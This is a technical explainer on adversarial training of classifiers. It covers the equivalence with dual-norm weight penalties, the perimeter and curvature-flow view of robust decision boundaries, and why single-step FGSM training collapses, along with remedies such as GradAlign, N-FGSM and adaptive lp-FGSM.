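Convergence is shown only for a subsequence of step sizes because several curves of maximal slope can leave the same point, so the limit might depend on which step sizes one looks at. For example, take the l-infinity norm in two dimensions and let the loss be $x_1$, so that the second entry has no effect. The paths $(t, 0)$ and $(t, t)$ both obey the speed limit and raise the loss equally fast. Iterated FGSM always takes the path $(t, 0)$ here, because the second entry of the gradient is zero and the sign of zero is zero. For more complicated losses, such ties can leave the limit undetermined, and Weigand and colleagues do not expect the whole sequence to converge in the l1 and l-infinity norms. They leave the question open for the norms in between.

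## Adversarial training as a penalty on the dual norm

For a linear model, training on worst-case inputs amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, and the norm in that penalty is the dual of the perturbation norm. A linear model computes the score $\langle w, x\rangle$, so adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $\langle w, \delta\rangle$. By the definition of the dual norm, the changes an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can make are exactly those between $-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$, inclusive.

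The attacker picks a score from an interval. If the loss is a convex function of the score, its maximum is at one end of the interval, so we can find the worst-case loss by checking the two endpoints. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves this for general convex losses and any norm.

### Classification and regression

Take labels $y = \pm 1$ and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle})$. The loss falls as the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ grows, so the attacker chooses the end of the interval with the smaller margin:

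$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \log\!\big(1+e^{-y\langle w,\,x+\delta\rangle}\big) = \log\!\big(1+e^{-(y\langle w,x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*})}\big).$$

Every example loses the same amount of margin, whatever its input. With $w = (3,-4)$ and a radius of 0.1, an l-infinity attack takes 0.7 off each margin, an l2 attack 0.5 and an l1 attack 0.4. (The smallest of these reduced margins, divided by a norm of the weights, is the robust margin.)

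Because the penalty is inside the loss, its effect depends on how well the model already classifies the example. Reducing the margin by 0.7 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.55 for an example with a margin of 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.013 for one with a margin of 5.

In regression, $y$ is a number to predict and the usual loss is the square of the residual $a = y - \langle w,x\rangle$. The attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, which gives

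$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \big(y-\langle w,x+\delta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|a| + \varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\big)^2 .$$

### Why this is neither ridge regression nor the Lasso

Statisticians have long added penalties on the weights to the mean squared error. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, and the Lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Since the l1 norm is the dual of the l-infinity norm, it is tempting to say that l-infinity adversarial training is the Lasso. Expanding the square shows otherwise. Averaged over $m$ examples, the worst-case loss is

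$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\,\bar a\,\|w\|_{p^*} \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_{p^*}^2, \qquad \bar a = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m |a_i| .$$

The middle term looks like the Lasso penalty when $p=\infty$, but its coefficient contains the mean absolute residual $\bar a$, which depends on $w$, so this part of the penalty weakens as the model fits better. The last term is the ridge penalty when $p=2$, but the middle term is always present too. When $p=\infty$, the last term penalizes the square of the l1 norm, which neither the Lasso nor ridge regression uses.

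For a model with one weight, fitted to the single example $x=1$, $y=1$, ridge regression gives $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$ and the Lasso gives $w = 1-\lambda/2$ for $\lambda$ up to 2, so both shrink the weight gradually as $\lambda$ grows. Adversarial training instead minimizes $(|1-w| + \varepsilon|w|)^2$. The solution is exactly $w=1$ if $\varepsilon < 1$, because moving $w$ towards 1 lowers $|1-w|$ faster than it raises $\varepsilon|w|$, and exactly $w=0$ if $\varepsilon > 1$.

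Similar jumps occur in larger models. When a model has more weights than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues show that for every radius up to a threshold that can be computed from the data, adversarial training gives the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression and the Lasso approach such a solution only as $\lambda$ goes to zero. In synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of the adversarially trained model dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

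Yet on a well-known dataset of 442 diabetes patients and ten variables, the weights from l-infinity training were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso. The formula explains this too. Suppose every response is positive, every feature has mean zero and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its response. All residuals are then positive, so $\bar a$ is the mean residual. The predictions average to zero, so $\bar a$ equals the mean response, which is constant. The penalty is then an increasing function of $\|w\|_{p^*}$ alone, so each adversarial solution is also a Lasso solution (or a ridge solution, for l2 attacks) for some $\lambda$, though no closed formula connects $\varepsilon$ with $\lambda$.

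### Earlier results in robust regression

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor had connected regularization with worst-case errors before adversarial training of neural networks existed. They bounded the errors feature by feature. Let $\zeta_j$ be the vector of errors in feature $j$ across all $m$ examples, with l2 norm at most $\varepsilon$, and let $a$ now stand for the vector of residuals. The worst case lines up every $\zeta_j$ with the residual vector, with a sign that makes the residuals longer, and the length of the residual vector grows from $\|a\|_2$ to

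$$\|a\|_2 + \varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

Minimizing this expression is the square-root Lasso. The l1 norm appears here because the errors of separate features add up, and the l-infinity norm is not involved. Adversarial training instead bounds the errors in each example, so in a medical dataset the limit applies to each patient's record rather than to each measurement across all patients. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor also proved a robustness result for support vector machines, and Ribeiro and colleagues regard their own formula for classification as a generalization of it.

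A shared budget leads to the square-root Lasso as well. Let the attacker distribute changes of different sizes over the examples, as long as their root mean square stays within $\varepsilon$. The best strategy spends more on examples with larger residuals, and the worst-case mean squared error becomes

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1m\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2} + \varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\Big)^2 .$$

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) cites an identity of this form as the model case of an exact link between robustness and regularization.

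The square-root Lasso and l-infinity adversarial training can be tuned without knowing how noisy the responses are. To guarantee a given accuracy, the Lasso needs a $\lambda$ proportional to this noise, which is seldom known. In adversarial training the noise already enters the penalty through $\bar a$, so a suitable radius doesn't depend on the noise level. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, tried a default radius of this kind on the genomes of 504 wheat lines. The adversarially trained model explained 35% of the variance in a trait, against 38% for a Lasso tuned by cross-validation, a gap well within the spread of either estimate.

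### Smooth networks and the input gradient

A neural network has no single weight vector whose dual norm one could penalize. For a small radius the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes its place. If the loss is twice differentiable in the input, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$, then

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \langle g,\delta\rangle + \tfrac12\langle \delta, H\delta\rangle + \dots$$

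Keeping only the first two terms and maximizing over the ball gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_{p^*} .$$

To first order, adversarial training therefore adds a penalty on the dual norm of the input gradient. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, credit this observation to Finlay and Oberman. They also warn that such approximations compare the values of two objectives at a small radius and do not establish that their minimizers are similar.

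The formula neglects the curvature term $\tfrac12\langle\delta,H\delta\rangle$. This term shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, but in an l-infinity attack on a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 entries of $\delta$ has size $\varepsilon$, so the term sums over more than nine million pairs of entries. Whether it stays small depends on how much the contributions from these pairs cancel.

Even a linear model has a curvature term, because the loss is nonlinear even when the score is linear in the input. In the earlier example with a margin of 1 and a reduction of 0.7, the exact worst-case loss is 0.554. The gradient penalty gives an estimate of 0.502, and adding the second-order term raises it to 0.550.

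With the squared loss, the omission can change which model is preferred. The gradient penalty, $2\varepsilon|a|\,\|w\|_{p^*}$, is zero when the residual is zero, so it is the same for every perfect fit, however large the weights. The exact worst-case loss of a perfect fit is $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_{p^*}^2$, the term that the approximation drops, so perfect fits with a smaller $\|w\|_{p^*}$ are more robust. In networks, curvature near the training points also contributes to catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of single-step training.

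### The operator norm of the Jacobian

An attacker can also try to change the network's whole output rather than its loss. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) studies networks with ReLU activations, which divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear in each. If $x$ and $x+\delta$ lie in the same region, the vector $f$ of logits (class scores) satisfies $f(x+\delta) = f(x) + J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input.

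Let the attacker maximize $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q$, and let training add $\lambda$ times the result to the ordinary loss. If the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lies in one linear region, the maximum is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\|_q = \varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q}, \qquad \|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1}\|Jv\|_q .$$

The number $\|J\|_{p,q}$ is the $(p,q)$ operator norm. It is the largest factor by which the linearized network stretches an input change, with the input change measured in $l_p$ and the output change in $l_q$. If the network has a single linear output with weights $w$, $J$ has one row and its operator norm is $\|w\|_{p^*}$. The penalty is data-dependent because $J$ varies from one input to the next.

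Computing the operator norm can be harder than defining it. It is easy for $p=1$, where it is the largest $l_q$ norm of a column of $J$, and for $q=\infty$, where it is the largest $l_{p^*}$ norm of a row. For l-infinity attacks with the output measured in the l2 norm, the exact computation is NP-hard. The theorem of Roth and colleagues is accordingly about two procedures. PGD training with this attack is equivalent to penalizing the operator norm as estimated by a power method, provided that

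- the ball lies inside one linear region,
- the attack's step size goes to infinity, and
- $p$ and $q$ are each 1, 2 or infinity.

With an infinite step size, the old perturbation no longer affects the projection, so each step replaces it. For $p=q=2$, this is the same power iteration as in Sun's replacement update. For other norms, the method still multiplies by $J$ and then by its transpose, but it reshapes the vector according to $q$ after the first multiplication and takes the steepest direction for $p$ after the second.

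This reading led Roth and colleagues to argue that a gradient penalty, or training on single-step attacks, may not protect against iterated attacks. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $J^\top u$, where $u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The penalty limits $\|J^\top u\|_{p^*}$ only for this $u$, so the network may still be far more sensitive in another output direction.

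For the cross-entropy loss, $u$ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. If the probabilities are 0.90 for the correct class, 0.09 for a second and 0.01 for a third, then $u = (-0.10, 0.09, 0.01)$. Suppose each logit depends only on its own input entry, with slopes 1, 1 and 5. The third logit is the easiest to raise, but the third entry of the gradient, $(-0.10, 0.09, 0.05)$, is the smallest in magnitude.

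One full step of an l2 attack of radius 1 leaves the correct class ahead of the third class by 2.1 in logits. That step raises the third class's probability, so the next gradient gives that class more weight. Replacing the perturbation cuts the lead to 0.4, and replacing it again puts the third class ahead by 0.6. One step fails here even though the network is exactly linear. With only two classes, later steps could not succeed where the first failed, because $u$ would always point along the same line and one step would be the best possible attack in a linear region.

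Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer network and a larger residual network on CIFAR-10, and set the strength of each penalty so that accuracy on unaltered images matched that of adversarial training. The data-dependent spectral penalty gave the same robust accuracy as adversarial training over a range of radii. A global penalty on the spectral norm of each weight matrix hardly improved robust accuracy. The product of those norms bounds the network's sensitivity everywhere, including the gaps between classes, where a good classifier's output has to change sharply.

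The condition on linear regions rarely holds exactly, but the adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear up to the training radius, unlike ordinary networks. The theorem also assumes a loss on the distance between logits, whereas most attacks maximize the cross-entropy. The main tests used attacks of only ten steps.

### When the classifier is any region of space

Counting errors instead of using a smooth loss leads to an exact penalty without any linearity. Let the labels be 0 and 1, and let $A$ be the region of input space where the classifier answers 1. It may be any (measurable) region, not just one that some particular network can represent. An attacker can cause an error on an example with label 0 if the input lies in $A$ already, or if $A$ is less than $\varepsilon$ away. For label 1 the same holds with the complement of $A$. The adversarial risk, the probability of an error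 under attack, is therefore

$$\text{adversarial risk}(A) = \text{ordinary risk}(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A) = \frac1\varepsilon\left[\int_{\text{outer strip}} \rho_0\,dx + \int_{\text{inner strip}} \rho_1\,dx\right].$$

$\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the densities of the two classes, weighted by how common each class is. The outer strip contains the points outside $A$ that are less than $\varepsilon$ from it, and the inner strip contains the points of $A$ that are less than $\varepsilon$ from its complement. Bungert and colleagues call $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ a nonlocal perimeter because it measures the boundary of $A$ by the data on either side. The identity holds for every radius and any metric, including those given by $l_p$ norms.

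The perturbation norm determines how thick the strips are. Consider a straight piece of boundary with unit normal $n$, meaning that $n$ has Euclidean length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary. A change $\delta$ moves an input a Euclidean distance $\langle n,\delta\rangle$ towards the other side, which is at most $\varepsilon\|n\|_{p^*}$. As the radius shrinks, and if the densities are continuous, the perimeter approaches

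$$\int_{\partial A} \rho\,\|n\|_{p^*}\,dS, \qquad \rho = \rho_0+\rho_1 ,$$

where $\partial A$ is the boundary and $dS$ an element of its length or area. The geometric fact behind this is older than adversarial training. Chambolle, Lisini and Lussardi (2012), in *A Remark on the Anisotropic Outer Minkowski content*, show that thickening a set by a small copy of a convex body adds, to first order, a perimeter whose cost depends on direction.

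Under l-infinity attacks, the penalty on a boundary with unit normal $n$ is $\|n\|_1$ per unit length. This is 1 for an axis-aligned boundary, with a normal such as $(1,0)$, and $\sqrt2$ for a diagonal boundary with normal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The diagonal of a unit square has length $\sqrt2$, so its total penalty is 2, the same as for a staircase between the same corners.

The table compares three shapes of area 1 in the plane, with a uniform density of 1.

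| Shape | Cost under l1 attacks | Cost under l2 attacks | Cost under l-infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 3.19 | 3.54 | 4.51 |
| Square with sides along the axes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Square turned by 45 degrees | 2.83 | 4 | 5.66 |

For each attack, the cheapest shape is the unit ball of its own norm.

In $d$ dimensions, the penalty per unit area of decision boundary under $\ell_\infty$ attacks ranges from 1 to $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. A linear classifier's boundary has unit normal $w/\|w\|_2$, so its penalty per unit area is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This is lowest when the classifier uses a single feature, which is the geometric counterpart of the Lasso's preference for sparse weights.

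At small radii, the perimeter mostly determines which minimizer of the ordinary risk is selected. These minimizers are the Bayes classifiers, which predict 1 where $\rho_1 > \rho_0$. If the two densities are equal on a whole region, the boundary can lie anywhere in it without changing the ordinary risk. Bungert and Stinson show, for Euclidean balls, that robust classifiers converge to a Bayes classifier with the smallest limiting perimeter as the radius goes to zero. Their proof allows densities with jumps, in which case the weight on the boundary depends on the densities on both sides.

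### Steepest descent on the perimeter

If adversarial training penalizes perimeter, repeating it might shorten the boundary step by step. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, turn this idea into a theorem for a modified training scheme. It starts from the Bayes classifier $A_0$ and computes each new region from the last:

$$A_{k+1} \in \arg\min_A \int_{A\,\triangle\,A_k} \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\partial A_k)}{\varepsilon}\,\rho(x)\,dx + \mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

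where $A\,\triangle\,A_k$ is the set of points on which the old and new classifiers disagree.

Shifting a piece of the boundary by a small distance $s$ adds a penalty of about $s^2/(2\varepsilon)$ per unit length, times the density, to the integral. Steepest descent has the same form, with a penalty of $\|h\|^2/(2\eta)$ on a step $h$. Here the step size is $\varepsilon$, the function to minimize is the perimeter, and the norm is the l2 norm of the boundary's displacement, weighted by the density.

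As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero and the number of iterations grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, the boundary follows a weighted mean curvature flow. Its inward speed at each point is

$$H - \langle \nabla\log\rho,\,\nu\rangle ,$$

where $\nu$ is the inward unit normal and $H$ now denotes the mean curvature, positive for a ball. Strongly curved parts flatten first, and the boundary drifts towards places with less data. With a uniform density, a disc of radius $R$ in the plane shrinks at speed $1/R$, so a disc of radius 1 vanishes at time $1/2$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that takes about 50 rounds of training.

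The convergence theorem assumes Euclidean balls, smooth densities bounded away from zero, and a Bayes region with a smooth boundary inside a bounded convex domain. It holds until the first singularity, such as when a region vanishes or pinches in two.

Without the distance factor, the scheme would not move at all from a smooth starting region when $\varepsilon$ is small. Shifting the boundary by $s$ would then add a penalty of about $s/\varepsilon$ but reduce the perimeter by only about $sH$. Ordinary adversarial training has no distance factor, but the ordinary risk can take its place. Moving away from the Bayes classifier raises this risk in proportion to $|\rho_1-\rho_0|$, which is zero on the Bayes boundary and typically grows with the distance from it. A single training run at a small radius therefore resembles one step of the flow. Bungert and colleagues cautiously suggest that adversarial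 training may work partly because it shortens the decision boundary. The theorem itself concerns regions in space and a scheme that needs the distance to the boundary, which takes a lot of computation in high dimension.

### How far a robust boundary moves

A robust classifier trades some ordinary accuracy for a smaller perimeter, which can move its boundary away from the Bayes boundary. In one dimension, we can calculate how far. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 to the left of a threshold $t$. The best threshold under attack satisfies $\rho_0(t+\varepsilon) = \rho_1(t-\varepsilon)$, and the Bayes threshold satisfies the same equation with $\varepsilon = 0$. If the densities are smooth and have different slopes where they cross, the two thresholds differ by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$.

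*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) extends this to any number of dimensions and any perturbation norm. It uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other, within a bounded part of space. This distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the Bayes region may have corners, and at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if its boundary is regular with respect to the perturbation norm. Both results require the difference between the class densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

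Under l2 attacks, cutting off a corner of size $s$ in the plane shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $s$, which lowers the penalty by about $\varepsilon s$. The cut changes the answer on an area of about $s^2$, where the densities differ by about $s$, so the ordinary risk rises by about $s^3$. Cutting therefore lowers the sum of the risk and the penalty until $s$ reaches the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

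Under l-infinity attacks, cutting the corner off an axis-aligned square doesn't reduce the penalty, because the diagonal edge is penalized as much as the two pieces of side it replaces. The square counts as regular for that norm, so the bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ applies despite its corners.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. With $d = 3072$ and a radius of 0.03, this is about 0.999, whereas $\sqrt{0.03}$ is 0.17. The exponent no longer depends on the dimension, but the constants do. For regular boundaries, the constant grows in proportion to $d$ if the other properties of the densities stay fixed, so the bound could still be uninformative for images.

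The result also covers finite training sets, but the required number of examples grows like $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. Even for $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 1.5$, that is on the order of $10^{15}$ examples.

Morris and colleagues contrast their bounds with earlier examples by Tsipras and colleagues and by Nakkiran, in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. Nakkiran attributed this to the simplicity of the classifiers rather than to robustness itself, and the new bounds support that explanation when the classifier can be any region. A network of fixed size lies between a linear classifier and an arbitrary region, and neither result determines how much accuracy such a network must lose to be robust.

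## Why training on a single attack step can fail

FGSM builds its attack with one extra gradient per weight update, whereas ten-step PGD needs ten. Training on FGSM examples would therefore save most of the computation in adversarial training if it worked reliably. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes the usual failure, in which robustness rises during the first epochs (passes through the training data), then vanishes within a few iterations.

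*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) shows a typical case, an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 13, its test accuracy under ten-step PGD fell suddenly, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. Unlike a model with ordinary overfitting, which does badly on new data, this network did well on new images, but only against the attack it had trained on.

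### How the loss bends

A weight update lowers the loss at the attacked input, $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. The aim is to lower the loss throughout the permitted ball, but the update can instead change the loss so that the gradient at $x$ points towards a harmless input.

Suppose the input has one entry, the radius is 0.03, and the loss after a change $t$ is

$$L(t) = 0.66 + 8t - 300t^2 .$$

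The slope at the clean input is 8, so FGSM moves to $t=0.03$, where the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.90. The actual loss there is 0.63, lower than at the clean input. With two classes and the logistic loss, the model misclassifies an input when the loss exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.693. It classifies the clean input and the FGSM input correctly but misclassifies every input between $t=0.005$ and $t=0.022$. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches one of these misclassified inputs on its first step.

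Once the loss has this shape, FGSM never reaches the points where the model fails, so training doesn't correct them. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a collapsed network trained at a fixed radius of 8/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply with a shorter step of 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The collapse doesn't lower accuracy on unaltered images, so measuring that accuracy won't reveal it.

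### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues addressed this by adding uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every entry, taking a sign step of 10/255 from there, and clipping the result to the ball of radius 8/255. They also showed that one can partly rescue a failing run by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch and stopping training when it drops.

The random start often only delays the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training failed around epoch 30, and a variant called FAST-FGSM, apparently the random-start version, failed around epoch 180.

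Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that random starts help because they shorten the perturbations. If the noise doesn't affect the gradient signs, the clipped perturbation has about 89% of the Euclidean length of a full sign step. However, N-FGSM, a later method by de Jorge and colleagues, doubles the noise and omits the clipping. Its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as a full sign step, yet it resists collapse better, so shortening can't be the whole explanation.

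Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, penalizes the bending directly. It adds to the training loss

$$\lambda\big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is uniform noise in the ball. The penalty is zero when the gradient has the same direction at both points. The extra gradient has to be computed and then differentiated with respect to the weights, which makes training almost three times as expensive as with FGSM.

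In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute this failure to tiny input gradients, whose signs can flip after a slight change in the weights or the input. Their attack step leaves input entries with such gradients unchanged. The choice of norm matters here because only an l-infinity step changes the entries with the smallest gradients as much as those with the largest.

### Is the l-infinity norm to blame?

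In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks. Training collapsed with L-infinity perturbations at 8/255 but remained stable with l2 perturbations at 32/255.

These two attacks differ in size as well as norm. In Euclidean distance, a full sign step of 8/255 is about 14 times as long as an l2 step of 32/255. In the conference abstract of this work, *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Mehouachi and Jabari restrict the observation to small perturbations. The failure is not limited to l-infinity attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) report it for attacks that limit the number of changed entries, and trace it to single steps that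 change the wrong entries.

To study when one step is enough, Mehouachi and Jabari write the best l2 perturbation as the solution of a fixed-point equation:

$$\delta^* = F(\delta^*), \qquad F(\delta) = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta)\|_2}.$$

If the worst perturbation lies on the boundary of the ball, the gradient there must point straight outwards, since otherwise moving along the boundary would raise the loss. The replacement attack described earlier applies $F$ repeatedly from $\delta=0$, while single-step training applies it only once.

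The iteration is certain to converge if

$$K = \frac{2\varepsilon\,\|H\|}{\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2} < 1,$$

where $\|H\|$ is the largest spectral norm of the loss's second-derivative matrix in the ball. A move of length $\|\delta\|_2$ changes the gradient by at most $\|H\|\|\delta\|_2$, and rescaling the gradient can add as much again, hence the factor 2.

The condition guarantees that many steps will succeed, but not that a single step will. With a Hessian norm of 10 and a gradient norm of 1, a radius of 0.1 gives $K=2$ and fails the condition, while a radius of 0.04 gives $K=0.8$ and passes. At the smaller radius, each application of $F$ reduces the distance to the solution to at most $K/(2-K)$, or two thirds, of what it was. After one step, the perturbation may therefore still be 0.027 away from the best one, which is two thirds of the radius.

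A single step can still work when the condition fails. If the loss is $\langle g,\delta\rangle + 5\|\delta\|_2^2$ with $\|g\|_2=1$, the Hessian norm is 10, but the first step is exactly right at any radius because the curvature doesn't change the gradient's direction along the step.

Mehouachi and Jabari derive the equation for a loss that is convex in the ball, and they observed the loss becoming convex in networks trained with their method. In a collapsed network, the loss can peak inside the ball, as it does in the one-entry example, where $K=4.5$. The equation then no longer describes the maximum. When $K<1$, the loss can't peak inside the ball, even if it isn't convex, because the gradient can't reach zero anywhere in the ball.

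For other norms, the steepest direction $s_p$ replaces the normalized gradient in $F$. The l-infinity version of $F$ generally has no Lipschitz constant, because the sign of a gradient entry jumps when the entry crosses zero. For finite $p$ above 2, the direction changes continuously, but very steeply when an entry is near zero. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore need gradient entries to stay away from zero, and their algorithm adds a small constant to each entry's magnitude.

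### Choosing p from the gradient

No single $p$ worked well in their experiments. At a radius of 8/255, training with $p$ of 2 or 4 was stable but reached only 20–40% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while training with $p$ of 32 or more eventually collapsed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a $p$ of 16 was already too high. Their adaptive method, $l_p$-FGSM, chooses $p$ separately for each example at every update, using two measures of how evenly the gradient is spread.

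The first measure adapts the participation ratio, which physicists use to count how many states an electron effectively occupies. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ entries it is

$$\mathrm{PR}_1(g) = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1(g)}{d}},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and its sign vector. If $k$ entries have equal magnitude and the rest are zero, $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is $k$. A concentrated gradient has a low ratio, and the sign step then points far away from the gradient.

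The entropy gap uses the shares $\rho_i = |g_i|/\|g\|_1$:

$$\Delta H = -\frac1d\sum_i\log\rho_i \;+\; \sum_i \rho_i\log\rho_i .$$

It is zero when all entries have the same magnitude and positive otherwise. It estimates how quickly the attack direction turns towards the gradient as $p$ falls from infinity. To first order in $p^*-1$, the cosine of the angle between the $l_p$ step and the gradient is $\cos\theta\,(1+(p^*-1)\Delta H)$. Mehouachi and Jabari ask for an angle of $(1-\beta)\theta$, which gives

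$$p^* = 1 + \frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta} - 1\right).$$

For $g=(3,-4,1)$, the participation ratio is 2.46, the angle is 25 degrees and the entropy gap is 0.277. Setting $\beta=0.01$ gives $p\approx 137$, and $\beta=0.1$ gives $p\approx 15$. With $\beta=0$ the attack is FGSM.

In the CIFAR-10 runs, both measures fell sharply when the collapse began, and the formula lowers $p$ when either one falls. The timing alone doesn't show that concentration causes the collapse, since a loss surface that is already bending could also concentrate the gradient.

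The remedy of lowering $p$ at a fixed radius shortens the step as well as changing its direction. Even if all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have the same magnitude, so that an $l_{15}$ step and a sign step point in the same direction, the $l_{15}$ step moves each entry only 59% as far.

### How far the noiseless method gets

The main experiments trained the wide network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at a radius of 8/255, with $\beta=0.01$ and no added noise. Against 50-step PGD with ten random restarts, adaptive $l_p$-FGSM kept 51.31% accuracy, compared with 50.12% for GradAlign and 49.51% for N-FGSM. Under AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks, accuracy fell to 42.43% for the adaptive method and 41.65% for N-FGSM, a difference not much larger than the spread between training runs. The advantage grew with the radius, and at 16/255 the AutoAttack accuracies were 25.89% for the adaptive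 method and 22.50% for N-FGSM.

Their figures for random-start FGSM at 8/255 are 0% under PGD in one comparison and 35.77% under AutoAttack in another. A single network could hardly produce both, so this baseline seems to have collapsed in some runs but not in others.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison, with the same architectures and training settings for every method and no extra data. Mehouachi and Jabari ran their method in this benchmark, with an 18-layer residual network, 100 epochs and $\beta=0.04$. The table gives CIFAR-10 results averaged over three runs, using the checkpoint from each run that did best against PGD on held-out images.

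| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 0.95 |
| Adaptive $l_p$-FGSM | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 2.81 |
| Adaptive $l_p$-FGSM with noisy start and consistency term | 49.62% | 1.42 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 3.52 |

The consistency term penalizes the squared difference between the logits at the noisy starting point and those at the attacked point. Together with the noise, it brings the method within half a percentage point of the best single-step methods in the benchmark. But the 49.62% result is not evidence for a remedy that works without noise, because the version without noise scored 46.77%, a percentage point below N-FGSM, which relies on noise.

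As a control, Mehouachi and Jabari kept the noisy start and the consistency term but replaced the adaptive step with an ordinary FGSM step. One of three runs collapsed: its validation accuracy under PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The other two averaged 49.34% under AutoAttack, nearly the same as with the adaptive step. In this setting, the adaptive norm mainly prevented an occasional collapse, though it also raised accuracy on unaltered images by about three percentage points.

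Without noise, the method can avoid catastrophic overfitting, but only with a $\beta$ that suits the dataset. On CIFAR-100, $\beta=0.04$, which was chosen on CIFAR-10, led to catastrophic overfitting late in training, after the checkpoint used for testing. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger $\beta$ for CIFAR-100, and their own 200-epoch runs, with a different network and optimizer, didn't collapse on either dataset.

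### SORA and the size of the step

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the failure to training attacks that vary too little in size and direction. A network trained only on perturbations of the same size can learn to lower the loss only at the points those perturbations reach. They call this epsilon overfitting.

Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the input gradients at the start and end of the attack step. GradAlign instead compares input gradients at points separated by random noise. PertAlign adds almost no computation, because FGSM already computes the starting gradient, and extending the weight update's backpropagation by one layer gives the other. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to drop around batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's cosine dropped at the same time but takes more computation.

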